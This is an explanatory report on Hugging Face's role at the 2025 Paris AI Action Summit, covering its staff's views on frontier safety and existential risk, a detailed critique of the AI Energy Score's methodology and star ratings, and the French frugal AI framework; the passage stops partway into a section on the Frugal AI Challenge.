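# Hugging Face at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

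## Hugging Face, the AI summits and the meaning of frontier safety

Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, runs the most widely used online platform for sharing AI models. In February 2025 it took part in the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international summits on AI. The company presented an energy rating for AI models there, helped organise an official contest for low-energy AI, and backed two new bodies: Current AI, which works on AI for the public good, and ROOST, which works on open safety tools. The first summit had dealt with the dangers of the most advanced models. The Paris agenda was much wider, which raises the question of whether Hugging Face and the organisations around it helped move attention away from those dangers.

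### The company and its people

Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers, and they named the company after an emoji. According to *Hugging Face*, a profile by the investor research site Sacra, the business found its market in 2018, when the founders open-sourced Transformers, the software library underneath the chatbot. It came with about 30 pre-trained language models that any developer could adapt. The company then built a site around the library where people upload models and datasets, and others download them, change them and upload the results, much as programmers do with code on GitHub.

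Much of what they share is open-weight models. Anyone can download and run such a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. The term "open-source AI" is stricter. It refers to AI released so that others may use, study, change and share it, and people dispute how much a developer must release to qualify.

In a submission to the White House's science office a month after the Paris summit, Hugging Face (2025) counted 7 million users and more than 1.5 million public models on its platform. Huang (2026) reported more than 18 million users and 3 million models in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, which announced that his company, the chipmaker Nvidia, had agreed to buy the platform.

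Hugging Face has its headquarters in Brooklyn and called itself a "U.S. company" in the White House submission, but TIME called it Paris-based when introducing an interview with Delangue some time before the summit. The founders' origins and the company's ties to France made it an obvious guest at a French summit, but within weeks of the event it was lobbying Washington as an American firm.

Most users pay nothing for Hugging Face. Large customers, including Google and Nvidia, pay for user management, security tools and premium computing power, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025). The company also sells storage to businesses and rents out managed graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). The same article puts annual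 revenue at $150 million and the total raised from investors at $395 million. The last funding round before the summit, in 2023, valued the company at $4.5 billion.

This business needs a steady supply of open models that are worth using. A firm that relies on a closed model rents access from the developer and never holds the model itself, so it has nothing to store or adapt on Hugging Face or to run on the chips Hugging Face rents out. In its White House submission, Hugging Face said firms choose open models because they save the cost of training from scratch, can tailor the model to their own work and don't depend on a single supplier. It added that the best open models had caught up with closed ones and in some cases passed them. These claims may be true, but they also serve the company's interests. A rule that stopped developers from publishing the weights of powerful models would leave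 it with fewer models to host, which is relevant when its staff argue that openness makes AI safer.

Three of those staff matter most to this account of the Paris summit. Delangue, the chief executive, began his career in product at Moodstocks, a computer-vision start-up that Google bought in 2016, according to Qualcomm's *Clement Delangue Bio*. Sasha Luccioni, the company's climate lead, was a research scientist with a doctorate in AI who had helped create CodeCarbon, a tool that estimates the energy use and carbon emissions of training code as it runs. She has since co-founded Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm she announced in May 2026. Yacine Jernite, who leads the team that studies the social and regulatory side of machine learning, came to the company from a doctorate at New York University and a research post at Meta, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written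 by Yacine Jernite*. Luccioni and Jernite had both worked on BigScience, a project of about a thousand researchers that released the open language model BLOOM in 2022. Jernite coordinated work on its data, and Luccioni led the study of its carbon footprint.

### What counts as frontier safety

Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, including catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Much of it consists of deciding in advance which capabilities would lead a developer to withhold a model or add protections. Meta published such a policy, its Frontier AI Framework, in the week before the Paris summit. Because Meta had campaigned so loudly for open-source AI, Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) welcomed the policy's concession that some models may be too dangerous to release.

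Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Preventing it is the part of frontier safety that gets the headlines. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with hundreds of others, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Frontier safety also aims to prevent disasters from which humanity would recover, such as an epidemic that a small group started with a model's help and that killed a hundred thousand people. Somebody who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can therefore still want strict tests of whether models help with biological weapons. In public arguments about AI, people often treat a dismissal of extinction risk as a dismissal of frontier safety as a whole.

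AI ethics deals mostly with harms that AI systems already do to particular people, often unfairly. For example, Luccioni, Jernite and their colleagues Christopher Akiki and Margaret Mitchell found the same biases in different AI models, according to Turing Post. A model doesn't have to be especially capable to do this kind of harm, since even a crude system for sorting job applications can discriminate.

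Trust and safety is the work of finding and handling harmful content and conduct on an online service. The field is older than frontier safety and developed around social media and online marketplaces. Hugging Face has to do this work like any other platform. Delangue told TIME that the company could enforce community standards to stop harmful models from spreading through its site.

All of this work is sometimes called "safety", and the categories overlap. A platform that removes a model built to write malware is doing trust and safety, and if the model were powerful enough it would be doing frontier safety too. But detecting abusive images and testing whether a model can evade its developers' control are separate tasks, and neither helps with the other. A summit's organisers can fund either one generously, neglect the other, and truthfully say they have paid for AI safety.

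### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The first two summits were mainly about frontier safety. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. During preparations for it, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned that AI could help people make biological weapons and that superintelligent systems could threaten humanity's existence, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*. He suggested that oversight might begin with a body like the UN's climate panel. Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to publish their protocols for managing severe risks and to identify the thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable". Four more companies joined later, and twelve had published a policy by December 2025, according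 to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Only the Bletchley Park meeting had "safety" in its title. The second was called the AI Seoul Summit, and France named the third the AI Action Summit. It took place at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs and a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) set out three objectives, of which only the first mentioned safety: to give a wide range of users access to independent, safe and reliable AI, to make AI less harmful to the environment, and to establish effective and inclusive global governance.

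The programme had five themes. Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the aim of each:

| Theme | Aim |
|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Build open public infrastructure for AI that brings social, economic and environmental benefits |
| Future of work | Promote uses of AI that raise productivity and well-being |
| Innovation and culture | Support innovation across the economy, the cultural industries in particular |
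| Trust in AI | Strengthen the means of building trust, on the basis of scientific consensus about safety and security |
| Global AI governance | Shape an inclusive international framework that builds on work at the United Nations and elsewhere |

Frontier safety fell under the fourth heading, along with every other reason people might have to trust or distrust AI. Public-interest AI, the summit's name for data, tools and infrastructure built as shared goods and not mainly for profit, had its own heading. That heading closely matched Hugging Face's business of hosting shared models and datasets, but the match doesn't show that the company helped draw up the list.

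The Paris summit was also much bigger than a meeting of governments. More than 800 people from public bodies, companies, universities and NGOs had been meeting in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, the French Foreign Ministry reported, and organisers held about 100 events around the world beforehand. An AI Action Week ran from 6 to 11 February, starting with a two-day scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, followed by a weekend of cultural events for the public. On 10 February the Grand Palais hosted a forum for companies, researchers, campaigners and officials. Heads of state and government met there on 11 February, when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration. More than 100 side events took place that day, including a business day at the start-up campus Station F and a meeting on AI's environmental impact at the ecology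 ministry.

An organisation could say it had been "at the summit" whether it had launched a product at a side event, sat in a preparatory group or helped draft what the leaders signed. These forms of participation carried very different degrees of influence.

### What Hugging Face staff had said about existential risk

Of the three, Luccioni had been the most outspoken. In March 2023 a group of researchers and public figures published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. She told Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site, that the letter was "essentially misdirection", in remarks that the blog Birchtree reproduces. She argued that the letter drew attention to hypothetical harms instead of the need for openness about training data and for laws about where and when people may use these models.

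Two months later, she criticized the extinction statement even more harshly. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she called the danger of AI destroying humanity "very hypothetical" and objected to placing it alongside climate change and pandemics, which were already hurting millions of people. She believed companies such as OpenAI wanted the public to think about extinction instead of consent, the legality of their systems or the false information they produced.

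Neither argument is quite as strong as it sounds. The statement named pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change. A full nuclear war has never happened, so a danger can evidently deserve priority before it occurs. The charge of self-interest fits the chief executives who signed, but it fits Yoshua Bengio much less well. He was a professor in Montreal, and he had also signed the letter asking for a pause, which would have badly hurt the executives' companies.

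Luccioni took a milder position in her TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think* (2023), which appeared online in the same month as the Bletchley Park summit. She was agnostic about existential risk rather than dismissive of it, telling her audience that neither she nor anyone else knew what would happen in 10 or 20 years. She wanted people to give priority to measuring and reducing "current tangible impacts", meaning carbon emissions, the use of artists' work without consent, and discrimination. She also suggested, half joking, that the habit of measuring might make later models "maybe less likely to kill us, if that's what you're into".

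Delangue's argument was different, and had little to do with whether the danger was real. TIME asked him about the view that advanced AI is safer in the hands of a few large developers, who are easier to control. He replied that the biggest risk was "to have power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". Spreading the technology creates counterweights, he said, and regulators cannot regulate what they can't see into. He has a point, since a government that depends on a handful of companies for its understanding of AI is in a weak position to overrule them. But regulators can inspect a model that the public can't download. Delangue also did not address the difficulty TIME's interviewer was pointing to, that once the weights of a dangerous model are public, nobody can withdraw them. He did mention that the platform lets developers share a model with only a chosen group, for research,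 say, which is a real safeguard as long as nobody in the group passes the files on.

Jernite and the co-founder Chaumond had signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories accepted that openly available models carry risks and can be abused, but said the same was true of closed technology. They argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that it was "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to see tight proprietary control as the only protection from society-scale harm. The statement therefore accepts the goal of frontier safety but disputes the means. More than 1,800 people signed it and acknowledged that they disagreed about how to release open models, so it is weak evidence of Jernite's own views. Other signatories included Anne Bouverot, later President Macron's special envoy for the summit, and Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister and by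 February 2025 its foreign minister.

Hugging Face also contributed to a more practical effort to combine openness and safety. In November 2024, three months before the Paris summit, more than 45 researchers, engineers and others took part in a programme leading up to the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting in San Francisco. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), one of whom worked at Hugging Face, reported the results. They wrote that the rapid rise of open models was "intensifying the obligation" to make AI systems safe, which suggests that they took the dangers of AI seriously.

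Hugging Face had no declared position on existential risk. Its public list of submissions and statements to governments has seventeen items from June 2022 to September 2024, and none has existential risk or extinction in its title. Several concern frontier safety. In 2024 the company responded to two US consultations, one on open-weight models with both civilian and military uses and one on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. A third response, Hugging Face's *2024 NIST GENAI Response* (2024), discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that generative AI could propose new molecules and make complex information easier to find, and it agreed with two empirical studies, by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, on how realistic the resulting threat was.

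## The AI Energy Score: what it measures and what its stars mean

The AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face took to the Paris summit, rates AI models from one to five stars according to how much electricity they use. It covers only inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, and not training. Its makers hoped people would use the rating to choose models, as they use energy labels to choose fridges.

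In *Light bulbs have energy ratings — so why can't AI chatbots?*, a 2024 comment in Nature, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues argued that existing green policies offered a way to deal with AI's growing energy demand. Boris Gamazaychikov was head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, a large business software company. He and Luccioni led the project.

### From a query to a watt-hour

The team tests models on ten tasks. Five involve text: generating it, summarising it, classifying it, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other five are generating, classifying and captioning images, detecting objects in them, and transcribing speech. According to the AI Energy Score documentation, the team picked these tasks because they were the most popular on Hugging Face by downloads.

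For each task, the team assembled 1,000 queries, drawn equally from three existing datasets. The text-generation queries come from WikiText, OSCAR and UltraChat and average about 370 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model runs all 1,000 queries ten times, and its score is the average of the ten runs.

Every official test uses Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. CodeCarbon, a measuring tool that Luccioni helped create, reads the chip's energy use through Nvidia's monitoring software. It records the energy used to prepare the input, process it and produce the answer separately. The model's score is the sum of the three, in watt-hours per 1,000 queries. CodeCarbon also measures the energy use of the computer's main processor and memory, but the team leaves these out of the score because they differ between machines.

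The team also fixed the settings that most affect energy use. The chip handles one query at a time (a "batch size" of 1). Models do their arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, except in text generation, where the team used 16-bit numbers because it didn't have enough chips to run the largest models at 32 bits. Many developers compress their models further, and the team runs each open model with whatever compression its developer specified.

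### How watt-hours become stars

Text generators differ so much in size that the team divides them into three classes and awards stars separately in each. Class A models fit on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, class B models fit on one H100, and class C models need several.

The documentation sets upper limits of 20 billion parameters for class A and 66 billion for class B. These limits don't follow from the team's assumptions. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number takes two bytes, and the team adds 20% for overhead. A billion parameters therefore need 2.4 gigabytes, so an H100 has room for about 33 billion, half the class B limit. Reaching the published limits requires counting the saving from 16-bit storage twice.

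There is a similar muddle in the rule for the stars. The documentation first describes five equal bands of energy use, then states that the lowest 20% of models get five stars and the highest 20% get one. Those are different rules. The February 2025 version of the AI Energy Score leaderboard shows which one the team applied. Its 32 class A text generators ran from 1.31 to 28.74 watt-hours. A fifth of that range is 5.49, and the stars match bands of that width exactly:

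| Stars | Watt-hours per 1,000 queries | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.31 to 6.80 | 9 |
| 4 | 6.80 to 12.28 | 8 |
| 3 | 12.28 to 17.77 | 5 |
| 2 | 17.77 to 23.25 | 8 |
| 1 | 23.25 to 28.74 | 2 |

If the stars had gone by shares of models, each row would hold six or seven.

Because the star bands are equal in width, one model that uses far more energy than the rest widens every band. In question answering, the largest version of Google's T5 used 178 watt-hours, which made the five-star band wide enough to include both T5-base, at 34.36 watt-hours, and a tiny version of the language model BERT, at 0.06. T5-base therefore has the same rating as the tiny BERT, despite using roughly 600 times as much energy.

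The classes can mislead even more. Microsoft's Phi-4 uses 28.74 watt-hours and has one star in class A. Meta's Llama 2 70B uses 1,648.51 watt-hours but has five stars, because the team compared it only with other very large models. A buyer who looked only at the stars would pick Llama 2 70B, which uses 57 times as much energy.

### Two small models with nearly the same score

SmolLM is Hugging Face's own family of small language models. SmolLM-135M has 135 million parameters and used 7.28 watt-hours per 1,000 text-generation queries. SmolLM-1.7B has more than twelve times as many parameters but used 7.64 watt-hours, only 5% more. SmolLM-360M used the most of the three, at 8.10. All three have four stars, and SmolLM-135M missed a fifth star by about half a watt-hour.

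A reader commented on Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), the post that introduced the ratings, to ask why two models of such different sizes scored nearly the same, but nobody replied.

The likely reason is that an H100 is far more powerful than either model needs. When it runs one tiny model on one query at a time, most of the chip sits idle but still draws power. Energy use then depends mainly on how long the answer takes, and a small model with many layers can take as long as a bigger one with fewer. The result for OPT-125M also supports this explanation. It used 1.94 watt-hours, about a quarter as much as the smallest SmolLM, although the two models are almost exactly the same size.

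This is a good reason to measure energy instead of guessing it from a model's size, but it also makes the measurement less useful to anyone who runs a busy service. An operator with thousands of users would process many queries at once to keep the chip fully used, and the larger SmolLM would then probably use several times as much energy per answer as the smallest.

### What the stars leave out

The most efficient text generator on the leaderboard is distilgpt2, a smaller version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. It writes poorly by current standards. The team advises users to weigh accuracy and speed along with energy, but the label it designed for developers to display shows neither. A five-star model that needs four attempts to produce a usable answer may well use more energy than a three-star model that needs one.

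The team deliberately left out training. It reasoned that people already know how to calculate the energy a training run uses, though they have to trust the developer's figures, whereas inference energy varies with hardware and settings and is much harder to compare. That is a fair reason to study inference first, but leaving out training means a model can get five stars even if training it used enormous amounts of electricity.

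The score also ignores most of the data centre. For anyone who wants the full figure, the documentation has a formula:

Total inference energy = (GPU + CPU + RAM + networking + storage) × PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. Most of the difference is electricity for cooling. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a later project by Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, assumes an American average of 1.45. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about 1.72 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy per 1,000 queries, and multiplying by 1.45 gives 2.5 kilowatt-hours. If that electricity comes from an efficient gas plant, which the documentation puts at 402 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the emissions are about a kilogram. This estimate excludes the energy used by other processors, memory, networking and storage. Users can estimate water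 consumption similarly if the data centre publishes how many litres it uses per kilowatt-hour.

The watt-hour figures also don't carry over to other set-ups. In August 2025 the company tested Phi-4 again for a blog post, Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025), using different prompts and a machine with eight older Nvidia chips. Phi-4 used 4.03 watt-hours for a single answer of 25 tokens, about 140 times the leaderboard figure, which works out at 0.029 watt-hours per query. Longer answers also use more energy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used four times as much for 100 tokens as for 25. The two Phi-4 measurements may both be correct, but a leaderboard figure is useful only for comparison with other figures from the same test.

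Finally, the rating measures energy use per 1,000 queries, but the effect on the climate depends on total energy use. A five-star model that answers a billion queries a day can easily do more damage than a one-star model in a university laboratory. Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, reported Luccioni's view that efficiency alone may not solve the problem while demand for computing keeps rising.

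### What "launch" meant

Hugging Face and Salesforce both presented the score as new in February 2025, when the project was about a year old. The team had planned to settle the scope in February 2024 and launch in April, according to an early web page, Hugging Face's *AI Energy Star Rating Project*. It missed that date, but by June Luccioni was discussing the ratings on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Energy Star Ratings for AI Models with Sasha Luccioni* (2024). The code repository dates from 22 July 2024, according to *AI Energy Score*, its entry in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software.

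A pilot leaderboard was running by December 2024. In *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025), a project summary published by the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, the applicants wrote that they had "already launched" a pilot and were seeking a place at the summit to promote it. Their work became an official summit project. The first full set of ratings appeared on 11 February 2025, together with the star label and a portal where developers could submit models.

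A government press release of 10 February, France 2030's *Découvrez les résultats des 35 défis « Convergence IA »* (2025), put the number of models at more than 200, but Hugging Face and Salesforce both gave 166 the next day. The companies' figure is the one to use because it matches the number of February entries on the leaderboard. However, it counts five versions of T5 three times each, once for each task they appear under, so the number of different models is about 155.

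Accounts also differ on whose project it was. ESG Today's *Salesforce, Partners Launch Energy Ratings for AI Models* put Salesforce first, as did other trade press, because Salesforce had issued a press release saying it was launching the score "in collaboration with" Hugging Face, the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. ESG Today reproduced the release's quotations. The Paris Peace Forum listed the project under Hugging Face alone.

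The Peace Forum was closer to the truth. Hugging Face owns the code and hosts the leaderboard, and its early project page lists several of its own staff and nobody from Salesforce. But Salesforce was more than a sponsor. It supplied a closed model for testing, and its employee Gamazaychikov co-led the work and was the Nature comment's second author.

The sources also differ on Meta's role. The application to the summit lists it as a partner with Cohere, Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon, but the two companies' launch announcements don't. The link was probably Carole-Jean Wu, a Meta researcher who co-wrote the Nature comment and is listed among the people involved on the AI Energy Score project page. She seems to have taken part without Meta itself joining the launch. The others listed there are Luccioni, Gamazaychikov, Jernite, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon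 and Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab.

### The December 2025 version

The team had promised to update the leaderboard every six months. In August 2025 it announced a new version for September, but did not release it until December. The main addition was a test of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Most leading developers had moved to such models since the project began.

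*The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reported the results. The team ran 40 open models on identical hardware, with prompts ranging from a question about a Super Bowl winner to hard mathematics. Models that reasoned used on average 30 times as much energy as models that couldn't reason or had the feature switched off. The researchers attributed much of the increase to the amount of text that reasoning models produce.

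The first version of the same story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff*, published on 4 December 2025, gave the figure as "100 times". Fortune's copy from the next day gives 30 without mentioning the change, so the source of the error is unclear.

The leaderboard supports the lower number. In the December version of the AI Energy Score leaderboard, the 18 reasoning entries average about 6,100 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, while the 17 ordinary text-generation entries added in the same round average about 220. The ratio is 28, close enough to 30 to suggest that the researchers divided the first average by the second.

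That is a different question from what happens when a user switches reasoning on in a given model, where the increase was often far larger:

| Model | Reasoning off or low (Wh) | Reasoning on or high (Wh) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 18 | 12,791 | about 700 times |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 18 | 9,462 | about 510 times |
| DeepSeek R1, 70B version | 50 | 7,627 | about 150 times |
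| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 12 | 547 | about 46 times |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5,313 | 8,504 | 1.6 times |

OpenAI's model stands out because its "low" setting still leaves reasoning on. DeepSeek's 50 watt-hours looks suspiciously small, since Llama 3 70B, which is the same size, used 1,720 in February. The team may have changed the set-up between the two rounds. The average of 30 is therefore a fair summary of this sample, but it doesn't reliably indicate the result for any particular model.

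In Hugging Face's test, the company's own model, SmolLM3, received one star for reasoning, with the second-highest energy use of all the reasoning entries. In February, Cohere's Command R+ had also received one star.

The December leaderboard has a more basic fault. The team promises in the documentation to recalculate older models' stars against the new models at every update, but it did not do so in December. The new class A models' stars fit a scale running from the lowest to the highest energy use among the December entries only, while the older models kept their February stars. As a result, Phi-4 still has one star at 28.74 watt-hours, while Google's Gemma 3 4B has four at 34.39.

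If the team had recalculated the ratings, Phi-4 would have gone from one star to four without using any less energy, because a new IBM model at 81.82 watt-hours had stretched the scale. The project's documentation suggests that lawmakers could require a minimum efficiency rating for models with many users. A minimum set in stars would shift whenever a wasteful model was added to the list, so a limit in watt-hours would make more sense.

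### The closed models that never came

Hugging Face could download open models and test them itself. For closed models, the team built a sealed software package that a developer runs on its own H100s. The developer then uploads only the resulting log files. It must agree to publication and confirm that the logs are accurate and unaltered, and that the model it tested is representative of the one its customers use. Nobody from the project sees the model, so the team has to trust what the developer reports.

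In its launch announcement, Hugging Face said it particularly wanted to test proprietary models with millions of daily users. The only closed-model developer identifiable on the leaderboard is Salesforce. Its TextBase-70B used 1,721.56 watt-hours and has five stars in the class for the largest models. Salesforce was a partner in the project and employed one of its two leaders, so this single submission is little evidence of whether outsiders were willing to take part.

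The entries from OpenAI and Google are models that anyone can download, such as OpenAI's Whisper and gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. Cohere's entries are also downloadable, although it was a partner and sells closed models too. Anthropic has no entry.

Some of these companies have published energy figures of their own choosing. Google estimated in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini service used 0.24 watt-hours, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put a typical ChatGPT request at about 0.34. These figures describe a whole service, so customers can't use them to compare two models. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. Salesforce had published one, but the claim holds for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the models most people use.

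Secrecy may not be the only obstacle. The rules allow only results from an H100, and Google runs Gemini on chips of its own design, so it could not submit a test of Gemini as its customers use it.

### After Luccioni and Gamazaychikov left

In May 2026 the project lost both its leaders when Luccioni left Hugging Face and Gamazaychikov left Salesforce to found Sustainable AI Group, a Montréal-based group that helps businesses limit the environmental impact of their AI use. BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture* quoted Luccioni as saying it would be hard to start such a group in the United States "right now". The article described the AI Energy Score as a Hugging Face initiative the two had previously worked on.

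Four months later they released a method for the models the score had not covered. CLEER, short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, starts with measurements of more than 20 open models under realistic conditions, with different chips and batch sizes. The researchers match OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models to the open models that perform most like them, and infer their energy use from those measurements. Outsiders can't directly measure the energy use of Google's own chips, so the estimates for Gemini start instead from the energy figure Google has published. The dashboard adds several things the stars omit, including cooling, idle machines and the emissions from making the hardware.

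Sustainable AI Group found that choosing a different model for the same task could change energy use more than thirtyfold. A typical session with an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps by itself, used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model. These are estimates, and for closed models other than Gemini they depend on the assumption that systems with similar performance use similar amounts of energy. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap News he hoped any developer who thought the numbers were wrong would "prove it with some actual data".

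The founders' new firm still recommends the AI Energy Score for open models, and Hugging Face still owns the code and hosts the leaderboard. No one seems to have been named to succeed Luccioni as the project's leader. The leaderboard's latest update is from December 2025, and another was due in mid-2026 under the six-month schedule. Nvidia makes the only chip accepted for official scores, and it will own the benchmark if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

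## Frugal AI in the summit's official programme

The AI Energy Score was one of two Hugging Face projects in the summit's official programme. The other was the Frugal AI Challenge, a contest for low-energy models. The challenge took its name from a policy the French environment ministry was already promoting.

### What makes AI frugal

Frugal AI is the French policy term for AI designed to do its task with as little energy and material as possible. Ecolab, the ministry's innovation unit, led the work on an official definition in the first half of 2024, with the standards body AFNOR and more than a hundred contributors. According to Ecolab's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), an AI service is frugal if it meets three conditions:

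- Someone has shown that the job needs AI, and that a less energy-hungry solution would not do.
- The producer, the provider and the client all follow good practice in reducing the service's environmental impact.
- They have examined how people will use the service, with the aim of staying within "planetary boundaries", the ecological limits of the Earth.

Only the second condition is about efficiency. The full French text, AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, therefore distinguishes an efficient AI system from a frugal AI service. If a company halves the energy its chatbot uses per answer, the system becomes twice as efficient. But if the company then builds the chatbot into all its products and the number of answers triples, total energy use ends up 50% higher than it was originally. The service would not have been frugal even before this growth if an ordinary search box could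 have handled most of the questions.

Economists call this a rebound effect. When total use ends up higher than before, they call it Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) called this outcome "highly plausible" for AI, which is weaker than showing that it has happened. They also discussed opposing views. One group of researchers had predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink as hardware and models improved. Two energy analysts, Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, had pointed out that similar forecasts of runaway electricity use during the dot-com boom failed because data centres became much more efficient. Luccioni and her co-authors replied that AI need not follow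 the same path, but agreed with the analysts that companies should publish better data.

The French definition sets no limit on total energy use, so it offers little protection against a rebound. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a cap on total resource consumption for this reason. The French framework is also not binding. The environment ministry has described it as a voluntary standard, but AFNOR states that nobody should present it as a French standard, since only the working group approved it. The working group excluded social and ethical questions and referred readers to other authorities for security.

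### The case against "bigger is better"

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* is the fullest argument for smaller models from anyone at Hugging Face. Luccioni wrote it with Gaël Varoquaux, a researcher at the French computer science institute Inria, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. The paper came out in September 2024, five months before the summit, and argues from five premises that researchers should stop treating size as the answer to every problem (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024).

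**Scale is only one cause of better performance.** They plotted results against model size or running time for six kinds of task, including medical imaging, object detection and text understanding, and found that the gains levelled off. Language models of the same size varied in performance as much as models of different sizes did. On tables of business data, methods built from simple decision trees predicted better than neural networks and ran much faster.

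Many valuable problems can be solved without large models. In a study predicting whether epilepsy patients would have seizures after surgery, deep learning did no better than logistic regression, a statistical method that runs on any laptop. A robot that could serve dishes and do other household jobs used a 22-megabyte vision model with 11 million parameters.

**The costs of scale grow faster than its benefits.** The number of parameters in large models was doubling every five months, while the price of memory had hardly changed in ten years. The authors did not expect efficiency to solve this. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the current boom in 2012, needed only a few graphics processors to match what had taken tens of thousands of ordinary processors, and developers responded by using far more graphics processors.

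Larger datasets are worse in some ways. Nobody can properly check or document a collection of billions of images. Research on LAION, a family of image datasets, found a disproportionate amount of objectionable content in the larger versions, and another study found child sexual abuse material in them.

**Scale concentrates power.** An H100 chip cost up to $40,000, and three cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023. The few companies that can pay for the largest models therefore make decisions that affect everyone else. The paper's example is OpenAI, which relaxed its ban on military uses in 2024.

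The first premise is the weakest. The paper's abstract claims to "refute" the assumption that scale drives improvement, but its evidence shows only that other things matter too, and its introduction concedes that scale is useful in some cases. Some of the flattening also comes from the tests themselves, because scores capped at 100% have to level off eventually.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might go from human-level to superhuman ability, attributes the field's recent success to scaling. According to the paper, performance often improves along an approximate power law as developers add parameters, data and computing power. If a model's error falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the remaining error by about 11%. Supporters of scaling emphasise that such gains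 are predictable, while critics object that each one requires ten times as much computing power as the last.

The two sides disagree about whether a small reduction in error is worth the money. It may be worth a great deal if it brings abilities that smaller models lack. Ravindran and colleagues cite research in which step-by-step reasoning emerged only when training had used about 10²³ calculations, though they add that such jumps may partly reflect how researchers measure ability. The examples of epilepsy and household robots don't answer this objection, because they only involve tasks for which small models are good enough.

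The objection strengthens the premise about power, since control of the largest models matters more if they really are much more capable. The premise is weaker if the critics are right about diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will let developers with modest budgets nearly catch up with the leaders. That would spread power more widely, but it would also put any dangerous abilities of the leading models within reach of many more people, which is a serious problem for frontier safety.

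Varoquaux and colleagues discussed such dangers in one paragraph. They called them "more speculative given today's systems" than the harm biased systems already cause, but said people should consider them in case AI becomes much more powerful. They argued that concentrated control makes all of these risks worse. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, went further and cited their paper in arguing that blind faith in scaling is itself a safety hazard. Opposing ever-larger models is therefore compatible with frontier safety, and someone who fears the most capable systems has an obvious reason to want fewer of them.

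### Thirty-five challenges from a hundred applications

French officials were already working on frugal AI when the paper appeared. Ecolab had published its framework three months earlier, in June 2024, and the ministry was running local demonstration projects. Their work was connected to Hugging Face's through Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer scientist who had worked with Luccioni on BLOOM's carbon footprint and whom AFNOR thanks for her part in the framework.

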